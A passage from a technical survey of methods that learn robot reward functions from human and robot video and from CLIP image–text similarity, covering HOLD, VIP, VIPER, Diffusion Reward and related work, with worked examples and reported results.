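so at every step the robot pays a penalty for its remaining distance. The researchers subtract $d(g,g)$ because many clips run on after the task is finished, which can make the regression predict a positive distance from the goal image to itself. The constant $c$ keeps the penalty small beside a reward of 1 for success.

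HOLD used no robot video before the robot began practising. In simulation, an arm trained with HOLD-C and the success reward learned to push a puck in 80,000 steps, while an arm trained with the success reward alone took 800,000 to reach the same level. In a drawer-opening task, the return with HOLD-C levelled off after 150,000 steps, and the success reward alone had not matched that return after 2.75 million. The drawer task needed an extra goal image of the gripper at the handle, because without it the robot only moved its arm to the final position.

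The same weakness appeared in the puck task when the researchers removed the success reward. The robot learned to match the arm position in the goal image and ignored the puck. A model can predict well how far a clip has run from the arm's position alone.

Tests on human video did not reveal such problems. Alakuijala and colleagues measured how well the distances from five versions of the model ranked the frames of unseen human clips. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, and the version with the lowest correlation worked best for learning the pushing task.

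### A distance derived from value learning

VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training) learns a similar kind of distance in a different way. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) treats the person in each clip as an agent that is trying to reach the last frame and gets a reward of −1 for every step before it. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$.

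Finding the best policy for such an agent would require its actions. But the problem has an equivalent form, its *dual*, in which the unknown is the value function and the actions disappear. Ma and colleagues derive it for deterministic transitions. They then skip the separate value network and define the value as minus a distance between embeddings, $V(o;g) = -D(o)$ with $D(o) = \|\phi(o) - \phi(g)\|$. Training minimises

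$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(o_0)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma D(o') - D(o)\big)\big],$$

where $o_0$ is the opening frame, $g$ the last one, and $o$ and $o'$ are consecutive frames in between. The paper prints the loss with different signs in the exponent, which contradicts its own pseudocode, as Liu, Wen and colleagues found in *TimeRewarder* (2025). The version here follows the pseudocode.

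The exponent is zero when $D(o) = 1 + \gamma D(o')$, so each frame is one discounted step farther from the goal than the next. If an earlier frame is too close to the goal, the exponent is positive and the loss rises. The other term reduces the opening frame's distance to the goal. Together, the two terms favour a distance that falls smoothly through the clip.

Liu and colleagues also proved that this loss has no minimum. If every correct distance in a clip of $N$ steps is multiplied by $c$, the loss becomes $1 - c\gamma^N$, which falls without limit as $c$ grows. Scaling keeps the frames in the right order, so the distances may still be useful, but training is not guaranteed to converge to them.

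The reward for a step is the reduction in distance,

$$r(o_t, o_{t+1}) = \|\phi(o_t) - \phi(g)\| - \|\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g)\|.$$

Without discounting, these terms cancel as in potential shaping, so a robot earns no extra reward by moving back and forth. HOLD's penalty does not cancel this way, but Alakuijala and colleagues found that it worked better with their distances than rewarding the reduction in distance, possibly because the penalty is less noisy.

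Ma and colleagues trained VIP on part of Ego4D and tested it in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera positions. A planner that searched for actions with high VIP reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more action sequences. With rewards from other pretrained image models, a larger search often lowered the success rate because it found more ways to score well without doing the task. Reinforcement learning reached 40% with VIP's reward and solved no tasks with the success reward alone.

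They also collected about 20 demonstrations, with actions, of each of four tasks on a real robot, and used them for behaviour cloning on VIP's features. Weighting each step by $\exp(\tau r)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ sets how strongly it counts, raised the success rate from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. Each rate comes from ten attempts. In this experiment, the reward only determined which steps of a good demonstration to emphasise, so the robot had no chance to discover behaviour to which VIP gave too high a reward.

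### A pause and a dropped cup

The simplest way to use time is to label frame $t$ of a $T$-frame clip with $t/T$. Suppose a five-frame clip shows someone putting a cup on a shelf. They lift the cup halfway, stop to look at their phone, let the cup slip back onto the counter, then pick it up and finish.

| Frame | What it shows | Label $t/T$ | Progress judged by the cup | Label with the drop marked as a mistake |
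|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup on the counter, hand beside it | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Cup halfway to the shelf | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Cup still halfway, person looking at phone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Cup back on the counter, hand beside it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Cup on the shelf | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Between frames 2 and 3 nothing happens to the cup, but the label rises by 0.2. By frame 4 the person has dropped the cup and undone all their progress, yet the label is higher than in any earlier frame. If the reward is the change in the label, dropping the cup gives a reward of 0.2, the same as lifting it.

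A less obvious problem is that frames 2 and 3 look almost the same but have labels of 0.4 and 0.6, so a model that sees one frame at a time and minimises squared error predicts 0.5 for both. It also predicts 0.5 for frames 1 and 4, which look alike and have labels of 0.2 and 0.8. A model trained on this clip alone would give every frame 0.5 until the cup reached the shelf, so lifting the cup would bring no reward.

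Counting the remaining steps doesn't help, because the labels are then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the dropped cup is labeled as one step from the goal.

Pauses do less harm in a large collection of clips, because people pause at different moments and the pauses partly average out. A typical Something-Something clip also lasts only four seconds, which leaves little time for pausing. But averaging does not help when almost every clip ends well. If hardly anyone drops a cup, the model has little basis for scoring a dropped cup.

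In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) marked the mistakes in 3,156 robot recordings by hand and divided each recording into stages. Their label rises steadily within a stage, falls during a mistake no faster than it rose before, and then climbs to the end of the stage. If the cup clip is a single stage, this rule gives the last column of the table. The drop now lowers the label only from 0.6 to 0.4, although the cup is back where it started. The pause still counts as progress because it contains no mistake. The method also requires the manual labelling that using time was meant to avoid.

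### Removing the hand

HOLD's robot matched the position of the arm but did not move the puck. Human video adds a further difficulty because the hand, the most informative part of the picture, looks nothing like a gripper.

The crudest remedy is to mask the hand by blacking out its pixels, but this leaves a hand-shaped hole that ordinary images don't contain. In *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023) ran a standard object detector on kitchen videos. Masking reduced the detector's average recall, a measure of how many of the handled objects it finds, from 0.263 to 0.236.

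Inpainting fills the hole with a plausible picture of what lies behind the hand. Chang and colleagues' model uses three earlier frames, roughly 0.75 seconds apart, in which the hidden part of the scene may have been visible. If a hand now covers a drawer handle that was visible two seconds earlier, the model can copy the handle from the earlier frame.

However, inpainting also removes the hand's approach to the handle, which is evidence of progress. Chang and colleagues therefore keep the hand's location but not its appearance. They mark the highest point of the hand with a green dot on the inpainted image, and later do the same for the gripper, so that the two look identical.

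They trained a model to predict progress from a single image, labelling the start of each clip 0 and the end 1. The training data were 348 clips of people opening drawers, 419 of cupboards and 261 of fridges. For the test, they recorded 25 sequences with a hand-operated grabber whose end resembles a robot's gripper. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted progress and the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match:

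| Input to the reward model | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Hand or gripper inpainted | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Inpainted, with a dot for the hand or gripper | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

Most of the improvement comes from inpainting. The dot adds only 0.009, a small gain for a test of 25 sequences. The measure also counts later frames as further progress, just as the training labels do. In the cup clip, scores that track the cup perfectly have a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the frame order, while scores that simply rise with time would have a correlation of 1. Value-order correlation, a common measure for newer reward models, has the same flaw.

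A better test is whether a robot can learn from the reward. Chang and colleagues had a real robot open a drawer by choosing a single number, how far to reach before closing its gripper and pulling back. It made 20 attempts in each round and used the seven with the highest reward to choose the next round's attempts. The reward with the dot led to a higher success rate than the other two rewards. A policy that chooses only one number has few ways to exploit a faulty reward, so the result is weak evidence about how the reward would perform on harder tasks. The inpainting also takes 13.6 seconds per image, which is too slow for real-time use.

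Other researchers edit the videos to show a robot instead of a person. In their survey of first-person video, Wang and colleagues describe Phantom, which replaces the human arm with a rendered robot. Phantom uses the edited videos to train policies, but an earlier system, AVID, translated human demonstrations into robot videos and used them to learn rewards for the stages of a task. Wang and colleagues warn that inpainting can alter the object or the point of contact. Such errors are particularly serious for a reward model, because those pixels show whether the hand is holding the object.

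### Rewards from human video in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods have overtaken DVD, HOLD and VIP, and VIP now serves mainly as a baseline. TimeRewarder still uses time as its label, but it compares two frames in either order. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a clip with $T$ frames, its network $F$ learns to predict

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. The reward for a robot's step is the prediction for two consecutive images, $r_t = F(o_t, o_{t+1})$, plus a bonus for success. The model needs no goal image. Pairs in reverse order have negative labels and stand in for the failures that the videos lack. When Liu and colleagues removed these pairs, success fell sharply on tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp the object, because the model counted failed grasps as partial progress.

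TimeRewarder was tested on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using 100 robot videos of each with no recorded actions. After 200,000 steps of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. On nine tasks it also did better than with the simulator's hand-written dense reward, which gives little guidance before the gripper touches the object.

For each of three tasks, Liu and colleagues recorded 20 videos of people and added one robot video. Training on either the human videos or the robot video alone gave low success rates, but training on both gave much higher ones.

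A reversed video is also a poor imitation of a real mistake. When a video of someone placing a cup on a shelf is played backwards, the cup moves smoothly down in a firm grip, unlike a cup that slips. Signed labels don't fix the cup clip either. The step from frame 3 to frame 4 is labelled +0.25, even though the cup falls. If frames 1 and 4 look identical, as do frames 2 and 3, the labels for lifting the cup average to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in tasks with back-and-forth movement, and suggest giving the model several past frames so that it can distinguish moments that look the same.

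The object-motion reward in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) drops time as a measure of value. At each step, it scores how closely points on the object follow the movement predicted from human video:

$$r_t = \sum_{p} \max\big(0,\; \cos(\Delta \hat p_t, \Delta p_t)\big),$$

where $\Delta \hat p_t$ is the predicted movement of point $p$, $\Delta p_t$ is its observed movement, and the cosine is 1 when the two have the same direction. If a demonstrator hesitates, only the predictions for that moment suffer. With a time-based label, the hesitation lowers the value of every earlier frame. The hand needs no inpainting either.

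The experiments compared this reward with VIP's on a real robot. Each run started from a cloned policy and consisted of 100 practice attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Before practice | After practice on VIP's reward | After practice on the object-motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45 | 23 | 77 |
| Fold a cloth | 45 | 8 | 73 |
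| Wipe a counter | 40 | 22 | 57 |

Practicing with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one attempt at the microwave, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward for the movement, but the object-motion reward gave it none because the door had not moved. In one of the cloth-folding runs, the robot made the same mistake that HOLD's robot made with the puck. It learned to skip the first corner and move its gripper straight to where the gripper would be at the end of a successful fold, leaving the cloth flat.

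With VIP's help, a different robot had folded a towel in 90% of attempts, but in that experiment VIP only weighted the steps of demonstrations. In this one, the robot tried new behaviour and learned from the scores, so the false positives affected what it did next.

The comparison favours the newer reward in one respect, because each of its models learned a single task from videos of that task, whereas VIP is one general model that takes a goal image. The results also varied widely between runs. One weakness of the object-motion reward is that it scores the direction of movement and not the distance, so a door that opens slowly earns as much per step as one that opens quickly. Wang and colleagues add that the task can fail even when the object moves as predicted, and that a robot may succeed in a way the videos do not show.

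Researchers have used large reward models to cover many tasks, and some of these models learn from both human and robot video. Wang and colleagues point out that the success of such models does not show whether feedback learned from human video would work as well.

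## Using a video prediction model as the reward

Without human labels, a model can learn to predict a frame's position in a video, or what happens next. A model trained only on expert videos should predict a robot's video well when the robot behaves like an expert, and badly when it does not. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). VIPER trains a video model on expert videos and freezes it. The agent's reward at each step is the log-probability the model assigns to the next frame, given the frames before it.

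Unlike the discriminator in adversarial state matching, VIPER's model never trains on the learner's behaviour, so the reward stays fixed.

### From frames to a reward

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. VIPER first compresses it with a VQ-GAN, a network that replaces the image with a small grid of codes, each chosen from a learned list of 1,024. The grid is 8 by 8 for simple scenes and 16 by 16 for more detailed ones. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then predicts the codes one at a time. If $z_t^i$ is the $i$-th code of frame $t$, the log-probability of the next frame is the sum

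$$\ln p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{t-k:t}) = \sum_i \ln p_\theta\big(z_{t+1}^i \mid z_{t+1}^{1:i-1},\, z_{t-k:t}\big).$$

This replaces the probability of the image itself, which would require summing over every possible combination of codes. The transformer computes the replacement in a single pass without generating any video, so the reward barely slows training.

The number $k$ sets the context window. VIPER's models handle 16 frames at a time in two of its three test domains and four in the third, and earlier frames don't affect the reward. Longer windows improved learning, with diminishing returns. Compressing frames into too small a grid of codes can lose the ball in the video game Breakout, and the reward then cannot depend on the ball's position.

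The agent's full reward is

$$r_t = \ell_t + \beta\, b_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability above and $b_t$ is a bonus for exploring, with weight $\beta$.

### Why a motionless scene scores well

The reward includes the bonus because the most probable behaviour can be quite atypical. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, even though that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur.

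The same thing happens with a drawer. Suppose there are only three possible pictures: the arm at rest, the gripper on the handle, and the drawer open. Experts in the training videos start slowly, so after a picture of the arm at rest, the model gives a probability of 0.8 to another one and 0.2 to the gripper on the handle. After the gripper reaches the handle, the probability of an open drawer is 0.9, and the gripper stays where it is with probability 0.1. A video of three frames can then go four ways:

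| Frames | Probability | Total reward without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, rest, rest | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | −0.45 |
| Rest, rest, handle | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | −1.83 |
| Rest, handle, open | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | −1.71 |
| Rest, handle, handle | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | −3.91 |

An agent that maximises log-probability over these three frames never moves.

What VIPER aims for is that the agent's videos should have the same distribution as the expert's. If $q$ is the distribution of the agent's videos $x_{1:T}$, each $T$ frames long, and $p$ is the model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

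$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x_{1:T})] - H(q).$$

The likelihood reward accounts for only the first term. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the agent's videos are. An agent that always stays still has an entropy of zero, so its divergence is 0.45. An agent that produces the four videos as often as the model predicts has a lower average reward, −0.97, but its entropy is 0.97, so its divergence is zero. Without the entropy term, the agent that stays still would score higher, even though it matches the model's predictions less closely.

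VIPER uses a novelty bonus in place of this entropy. One version, Plan2Explore, rewards the agent for reaching situations where several learned models make different predictions about what comes next. The other, random network distillation, rewards it for reaching images on which one network cannot yet predict the output of another, fixed network. Neither bonus depends on whether the drawer is closer to being open. Even so, the agent's behaviour in VIPER's control tasks collapsed without the bonus, and the best results came from weighting the bonus and the likelihood equally.

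The frame rate also affects which behavior earns more reward. In a longer episode of the drawer example, suppose the model assigns probability 1 to an open drawer staying open. Opening the drawer subtracts 1.71 from the total reward once, while resting subtracts 0.22 at every step, so opening earns the higher total after eight steps. With a faster camera, the arm might stay at rest from one frame to the next with probability 0.99, and opening would earn the higher total only after about 470 steps.

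Escontrela and colleagues had this problem with simulated robot arms. At the full frame rate, their model gave high likelihoods to motionless videos, and the trained policies rarely moved. They fixed this by using every fourth frame. In the original example, four steps after a picture of the arm at rest, the drawer is open with probability 0.47 and the arm is still at rest with probability 0.41, so stillness is no longer the most likely outcome. The problem came back when they replaced the transformer with a model that makes a single prediction instead of giving probabilities. Agents often settled into a fixed pose, which was easy for that model to predict.

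### VIPER on 28 tasks

The experiments covered 15 tasks with simulated moving bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, seven Atari games, and six robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark. For the Control Suite and Atari, the expert videos were the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes per task from agents trained on the ground-truth reward. For RLBench, they were 100 demonstrations per task from a motion planner. The VIPER agents saw only images and received no task reward.

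On the control tasks, VIPER performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, although that agent also had access to the full state. It also came close to the equivalent agent on Atari. On RLBench, it did better than the ground-truth reward, which the agent receives only after a long sequence of correct actions.

VIPER also outperformed AMP, an adversarial imitation method, in both the control tasks and the games. AMP did far worse on the control tasks when its expert data covered all of them than when it covered one, possibly because its discriminator learned to reject every frame of the current task, which left the agent with no useful signal. VIPER used one model for all 15 tasks, given a label for each task, and did not have this problem. The size of its lead is less certain because the researchers stopped AMP runs on the control tasks early when those runs were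 going badly.

In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score is always zero. When the opponent scored against a learning agent, the scoreboard showed a number that never appeared in those videos, the reward became noisier, and the agent played erratically. Training the video model with the scoreboard masked made the policies more stable. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports a related effect in a newer predictive model, whose error rose when an object changed colour although its physical state stayed the same.

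To test generalisation, Escontrela and colleagues trained a model on videos of two simulated arms, a Sawyer doing 23 tasks and a Franka doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. The videos never showed the Franka doing a task with a saucepan. The model still gave higher likelihoods to expert videos of the Franka doing that task than to random movement, and a policy trained on its reward learned the task. This is a useful result for the embodiment gap, but it covers only one new pairing of arm and task in a simulator, and the two arms differ much less than a human hand and a gripper.

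### Using the spread of possible futures

Likelihood can also give good behaviour too low a reward. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that VIPER's reward dropped sharply on expert videos outside its training data, although the behaviour in them was just as good. The paper's method uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The images it generates vary less after expert behaviour than after random behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between generated videos was 0.94 after expert behaviour, 0.90 when a quarter of the actions were random and 0.83 when all of them were.

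The reward is therefore the negative entropy of the model's prediction,

$$-H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_c)}\big[\ln p_\theta(z \mid z_c)\big],$$

where $z_c$ stands for the two most recent frames. VIPER evaluates the probability of the frame that actually came next. Diffusion Reward averages over the frames that the model itself generates, so an unfamiliar but harmless detail in the next frame costs nothing at that step. The exact value is out of reach, and the method estimates a bound on it from a single generated frame. This makes the reward noisy, which seems to help exploration, because a version without the randomness did worse.

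In the drawer example, this reward is −0.50 with the arm at rest, −0.33 with the gripper on the handle and 0 with the drawer open, so it leads the robot towards opening the drawer. But this depends on the probabilities, because a motionless scene can have a very narrow spread of futures. If the arm stays at rest with probability 0.99, resting scores −0.06 and the first move towards the handle lowers the reward.

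Diffusion Reward adds a novelty bonus and the simulator's success reward to its entropy reward. With all three, it beat the best competing method by 38% on seven gripper tasks and by 35% on three dexterous-hand tasks. The competing methods received the success reward too. Diffusion Reward also helped on five tasks absent from the training videos. In most tasks, the novelty bonus had a weight of 0.95 and the entropy reward only 0.05, but these weights aren't directly comparable because the two are on different scales, and the novelty bonus alone did much worse.

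Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TeViR*, tested VIPER and Diffusion Reward without the success reward on eight simulated tasks. Both methods failed at most of the tasks within two million steps. On one door-closing task, a policy trained with Diffusion Reward learned the right behaviour and then lost it. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Huang and colleagues had themselves called the success reward crucial for complex tasks.

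### Rewards and values from video generators in 2025 and 2026

As Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a predicted observation shows what is likely or feasible, not whether the robot has completed its task. Several newer methods therefore generate a video of the task and use it as a reference for the robot's behaviour.

TeViR generates eight video frames from the robot's first image and a sentence describing the task. It rewards similarity to these frames and gives extra reward for matching later frames, which the robot has to reach in order. A robot that stays still matches the first frame but earns nothing for progress. The reward depends on the quality of the generated video. When Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones, success at pressing a handle fell from 100% to 27%.

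*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference from CogVideoX, a large pretrained video generator. Adding its reward to the simulator's dense reward raised the return on a shelf-placing task from 154 to 814. *GenFlowRL* (2025) generates and compares only the movement of the objects, so the robot's appearance matters less.

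The most direct answer to the motionless scene comes from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*. From the preceding frames and the instruction, their model predicts how the scene's features should change over the next half second if all goes well. If $v$ is this predicted change and $u$ the actual one, the core of the reward is

$$\cos(u,v)\cdot m, \quad\text{with}\quad m = \exp\left(-\left|\ln\frac{\|u\|}{\|v\|}\right|\right),$$

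minus a penalty of $0.3\,(1-m)$. A robot that moves exactly as predicted gets 1. One that moves in the right direction but only a tenth as far gets 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, so stalling costs reward whenever the model predicts movement.

Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with a more conventional score from the same trained model, which measures how well the model fits the frame that followed. On 400 real-robot recordings, the new reward ranked a success above a failure 95% of the time. The conventional score did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But a score that only recognised human demonstrations would reach about 93%, because all 200 demonstrations in the set were successes and 166 of the 200 robot rollouts were failures.

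Training results give better evidence. Simulated robots trained from scratch with this reward almost always closed a drawer and a microwave. On four real-world tasks, training with the reward raised the success rate of a behavior-cloned policy from 17% to 34.5%.

Other researchers turn the generator into a *value model*, which estimates how well the rest of an attempt will go. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, start from a pretrained generator called Wan2.2. They give it three camera images and the robot's joint positions, and train it to produce the joint positions 50 steps later together with a single number. For step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the target for that number is

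$$G_t = \frac{T-t}{T} \;\text{ after a success}, \qquad G_t = \frac{T-t}{T} + 1 \;\text{ after a failure}.$$

ViVa does not use the likelihood of a video, so a scene doesn't score well just because it is predictable. But it needs joint data and a success label for every episode. As with other labels taken from time order, a pause still counts as progress.

Lv and colleagues used ViVa to improve a robot policy over two rounds of practice, and compared it with a value model built on a VLM. The success rate was 90% with ViVa and 70% with the VLM-based model for folding shirts, 70% and 60% for packing boxes, and 80% and 60% for tidying a paper roll. Without pretraining on video, ViVa detected half of the annotated errors in shirt folding instead of all of them. Also training it to predict future images made its values less accurate, possibly because the harder task interfered with the easier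 one. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), however, uses a single video model to generate actions, future images and values, and uses the values to choose between plans.

In box packing, the VLM's values correlated more strongly with frame order than ViVa's did (0.95 against 0.87), but the robot trained with ViVa succeeded more often. ViVa also detected more of the errors in that task (61% against 51%).

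## Scoring images by their similarity to a sentence

TeViR generates a video from a sentence and rewards the robot for following it. Another method uses less compute by skipping the video and measuring how well the robot's current camera image matches the sentence. It needs no demonstration or goal image. Most researchers have used OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) for this.

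### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a sentence into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1 and takes their dot product, the *cosine similarity*. This is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

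Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every image with every text. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its text, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right].$$

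The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned during training, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Minimizing the loss raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs relative to the $N^2-N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

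An early version of CLIP was trained to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a model that predicted the words in no particular order. Matching whole captions to images was four times more efficient than predicting unordered words. The final version of CLIP was as accurate on ImageNet as a well-known classifier trained on the collection's 1.28 million labelled images, although CLIP used none of them.

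This efficiency may make the similarity scores less useful as rewards. The networks can usually match a photo of an open drawer to its caption among 32,768 candidates by finding the one that mentions a drawer. The batch will rarely contain "a drawer that is not open", so training does little to make the networks represent the word "not" or the order of events.

### A sentence as a reward function

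Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP's similarity directly as the reward, a method they called VLM-RM. If $\mathbf g$ is the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and $\mathbf s$ is the embedding of an image of the current state, the reward is

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \mathbf g \cdot \mathbf s.$$

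CLIP needs to embed the sentence only once. During training, it scores stored images in batches, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards.

The similarity also depends on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor. *Goal-baseline regularisation* tries to reduce their influence with a second sentence, which describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf b$ be its embedding and $L$ the straight line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. The direction of this line represents the change from any robot to a kneeling one. The method moves the image's embedding part of the way towards its projection onto the line:

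$$R_{\text{Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s - \mathbf g\big\|^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this equals the plain similarity. With $\alpha = 1$, only the position along the line matters.

Suppose, in an invented example, that embeddings have two coordinates, with $\mathbf g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf b = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The line is then horizontal, and projecting an image onto it keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to 0.8. Three images receive these rewards:

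| Image | Embedding | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling robot, crudely drawn | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Standing robot | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Empty floor | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Plain similarity scores the standing robot above the kneeling one because the crude drawing lowers the kneeling robot's second coordinate. Full projection removes that coordinate, but it gives the highest reward to an empty floor whose first coordinate happens to match the goal's. The kneeling robot scores highest halfway between the two methods. Rocamonde and colleagues likewise found that most intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than 0 or 1.

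### What a simulated humanoid learned in 2023

They began with two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a mountain. Training on CLIP's reward solved the pole problem. They let episodes continue after the pole fell, because otherwise any positive reward, even a meaningless one, would have taught the agent to keep the pole up, since longer episodes would have earned more. Training failed on the car problem until they gave the mountain and the car realistic textures, after which the car reached the top in every test for most values of $\alpha$.

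In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues used a simulated humanoid, eight one-sentence task descriptions and no regularisation. They kept the first wording they tried for each task. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. The humanoid succeeded in all 100 test episodes at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. Its success rate was 64% for standing with hands on hips and 0% for standing on one leg and for crossing its arms.

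The robot's rounded feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspected that CLIP could not distinguish such small differences in posture. Regularisation did not fix the failure on any of the three tasks. One of the paper's authors judged all the episodes alone, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

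With the same task and sentence, the robot's success depended heavily on how the simulator looked. It knelt in 36% of episodes with the original graphics. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view of the body raised it to 100%.

### Measuring a reward without training on it

Training a policy and having a person judge the result takes a lot of computation and human time. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also compared CLIP's reward with human labels using EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed this measure in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) so that two rewards have distance zero if they differ only by potential shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor. None of these changes affects which policy is best.

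The calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward $R$ with a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Suppose shaping lowers every reward for leaving state $s$ by 5. The first term then falls by 5, but so does $R(s,A,S')$, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

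$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. For kneeling, humans label each image 1 or 0. Both rewards depend only on the state reached, so the first step just subtracts an average, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between CLIP's scores and the labels.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal for one reward cannot lose much under the other if $D$ is small and the chosen transitions cover what the two optimal policies do. The loss is at most

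$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the reward and $K$ grows as the coverage gets worse. The guarantee is loose. If half the transitions earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the bound rules out a total failure only when the correlation exceeds about 0.98, even with perfect coverage.

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models of increasing size on the kneeling task. The distance between the models' scores and the human labels fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size. But only the robots trained with the largest model, ViT-bigG-14, knelt successfully, and they did so every time.

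An average over many images can improve gradually while the trained behaviour changes suddenly. If a small model gives 0.31 to a robot lying down and 0.30 to a kneeling one, the robot learns to lie down. With a slightly better model that reverses the two scores, it learns to kneel, although the correlation hardly changes. The labelled images also came from policies trained with the largest model, so they may not include poses that the smaller models scored highly.

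### Comparing the goal with other sentences

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar benefit from size with a different reward. Their method compares the image with the goal sentence $l$ and with other possible goals $l'$, then converts the similarities into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{\mathbf s\cdot \mathbf g_l/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\mathbf s\cdot \mathbf g_{l'}/\tau}}.$$

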